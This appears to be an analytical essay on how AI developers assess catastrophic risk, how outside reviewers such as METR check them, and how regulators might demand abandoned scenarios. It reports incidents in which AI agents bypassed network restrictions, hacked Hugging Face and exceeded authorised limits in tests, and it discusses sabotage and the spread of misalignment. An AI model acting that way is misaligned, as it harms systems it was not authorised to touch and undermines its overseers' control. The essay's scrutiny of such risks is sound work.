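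There is also good evidence that AI developers do not simply dismiss dangers as too unlikely to matter. Anthropic cannot say for certain whether its recent models could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it treats the models as though they could.

Anthropic explains in the Opus 5 system card that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. A developer in that position loses little by saying that its model has crossed it. The thresholds for new weapons and for automating AI research are better tests of the developer's honesty, because a positive answer would cause it more difficulty. Anthropic has said, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not reach the weapons threshold, but a sincere assessor and one under pressure could both reach that conclusion.

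OpenAI made a more expensive judgement in August, when it slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the most serious category in its framework. It put the model in that category on 1 September and began a restricted release two days later. This approach puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Under it, the directors of the bank on the holiday coast could not have dismissed the tour operator's collapse just because nobody had shown them that it was likely. They would have had to act unless someone showed that it was unlikely.

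OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, it paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools after an agent in a training run bypassed another network restriction. Reuters then reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI would be unlikely to give up so much revenue if it thought the danger was negligible.

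But nearly all of this happened after the intrusion at Hugging Face, and a recent disaster should make both a Bayesian and someone who judges risk by ease of recall more careful. If developers go back to their old habits after a quiet year, even though their models are no safer, the availability heuristic will look like the better explanation. OpenAI also had a reason to look careful whatever its executives believed, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it about the incident and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

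Axios reports that Anthropic did not broadly slow its development in August. Anthropic said it had no plans to release its strongest model, which it calls Model 2, but its staff were using the model heavily. TheZvi notes that Anthropic may be holding the model back out of caution, or that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to release.

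Anthropic published much that made it look bad, which is perhaps the most persuasive sign of candour. TheZvi, who criticises the August report at length, says it discloses an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and was surprised that the company revealed so many of its mistakes. Employees have also spoken publicly, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. That makes the silence Morrison and Milliken describe less likely as a general explanation, but an employee may find it easier to sign a letter about the whole industry with many colleagues than to tell her own manager that next week's release is dangerous.

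### Outsiders who disagreed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, using some material that Anthropic did not publish. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that models such as Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

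METR criticized Anthropic's conclusion as unsupported but did not say that the risk was high. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from very low to low. Axios reports that Anthropic also admitted to being less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. The change followed both METR's criticism and the arrival of much stronger models, so we can't tell how much the criticism mattered.

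In another review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, though it thought several steps in the argument were weak. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

A few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a model is safe. Even if a model had a 20 per cent chance of causing one each year, there would be a 97 per cent chance of getting through the first six weeks without one. METR also had a better reason, which was that nobody had shown the model doing anything dramatically beyond its known abilities. When so many people use a model, a hidden ability has a good chance of being discovered quickly, though this is less reassuring if the model is dangerous only in rare circumstances. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, TheZvi similarly criticises people who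 think the risk must be falling because no disaster has happened yet.

The developer usually decides what outsiders get to review. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and on 27 June. Their 91-page analysis therefore covered how the agents behaved, and the public learned how staff had handled the warnings mainly from OpenAI, which, to its credit, disclosed them. According to TheZvi, a trust that oversees Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

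The European code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, but a developer can skip this testing if it shows that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Like Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5, the exemption for similar models saves effort but could carry mistakes from one assessment to the next.

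In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is there every day could hear about an alarm like the one on 27 June before anyone has decided how to describe it. She would be even more useful if she could publish her views without the developer's permission and the developer couldn't easily replace her. Otherwise, like the bank's risk officer, she may be able to write warnings but not make anyone act on them.

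Illinois has taken a different approach with a law on audits of AI developers. An auditor can readily establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and gave the results to the right people, but it is much harder to decide whether the company was right to call a scenario implausible. If the audits cover only compliance with the developer's own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

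Also in September, OpenAI proposed that developers should prepare safety cases before training new models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers normally assess a model after spending heavily on training it, when a bad result would waste the money and delay a release. Before training, they have less to lose by concluding that the project is too dangerous. Tohoku Electric was in a similar position when it chose the height of the Onagawa plant before construction. In the lawsuit experiment, too, people were less biased when they read the evidence before learning which answer would suit them.

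Before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. The developer could partly address this by promising in advance to stop if the model passes certain tests. Anthropic's experience with its pledge to pause suggests that developers may abandon such a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

### Scenarios that never reach the published version

Readers of these documents can examine the scenarios that developers included, but not the ones they considered and dropped. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview because they could help someone misuse a model or were commercially sensitive. It gave the full text to an internal team that looks for weaknesses in its safety arguments, and asked its reviewers to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. This is a reasonable safeguard against hiding an embarrassing passage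 in a finished report, but it doesn't cover a scenario that an author deleted from an early draft or never wrote down because she expected her manager to find it far-fetched.

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from Redwood Research, describes how misalignment might spread from one model to others while they are in use. It observes that, apart from Anthropic's report on Mythos, no company's report had explicitly discussed this scenario. The other companies may not have thought of it, or may have discussed it and decided it was too unlikely to mention, and their reports don't show which.

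Regulators see a little more. Under the European code, the AI Office receives a report on each model. California's law requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. These summaries could cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which customers may never use, but they contain even less about abandoned scenarios than a full report.

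A regulator or outside reviewer could ask a developer for the list of scenarios its staff first drew up and the reason for dropping each one. The British rule that banks must document their reverse stress tests has some of this effect. Staff might then propose fewer alarming scenarios, particularly if they thought a court might one day read the list. The Alabama subpoena could eventually reveal some of OpenAI's internal discussions, but OpenAI has already had an accident, and nobody has a comparable reason to search the drafts of a developer that has so far been lucky enough to avoid one.
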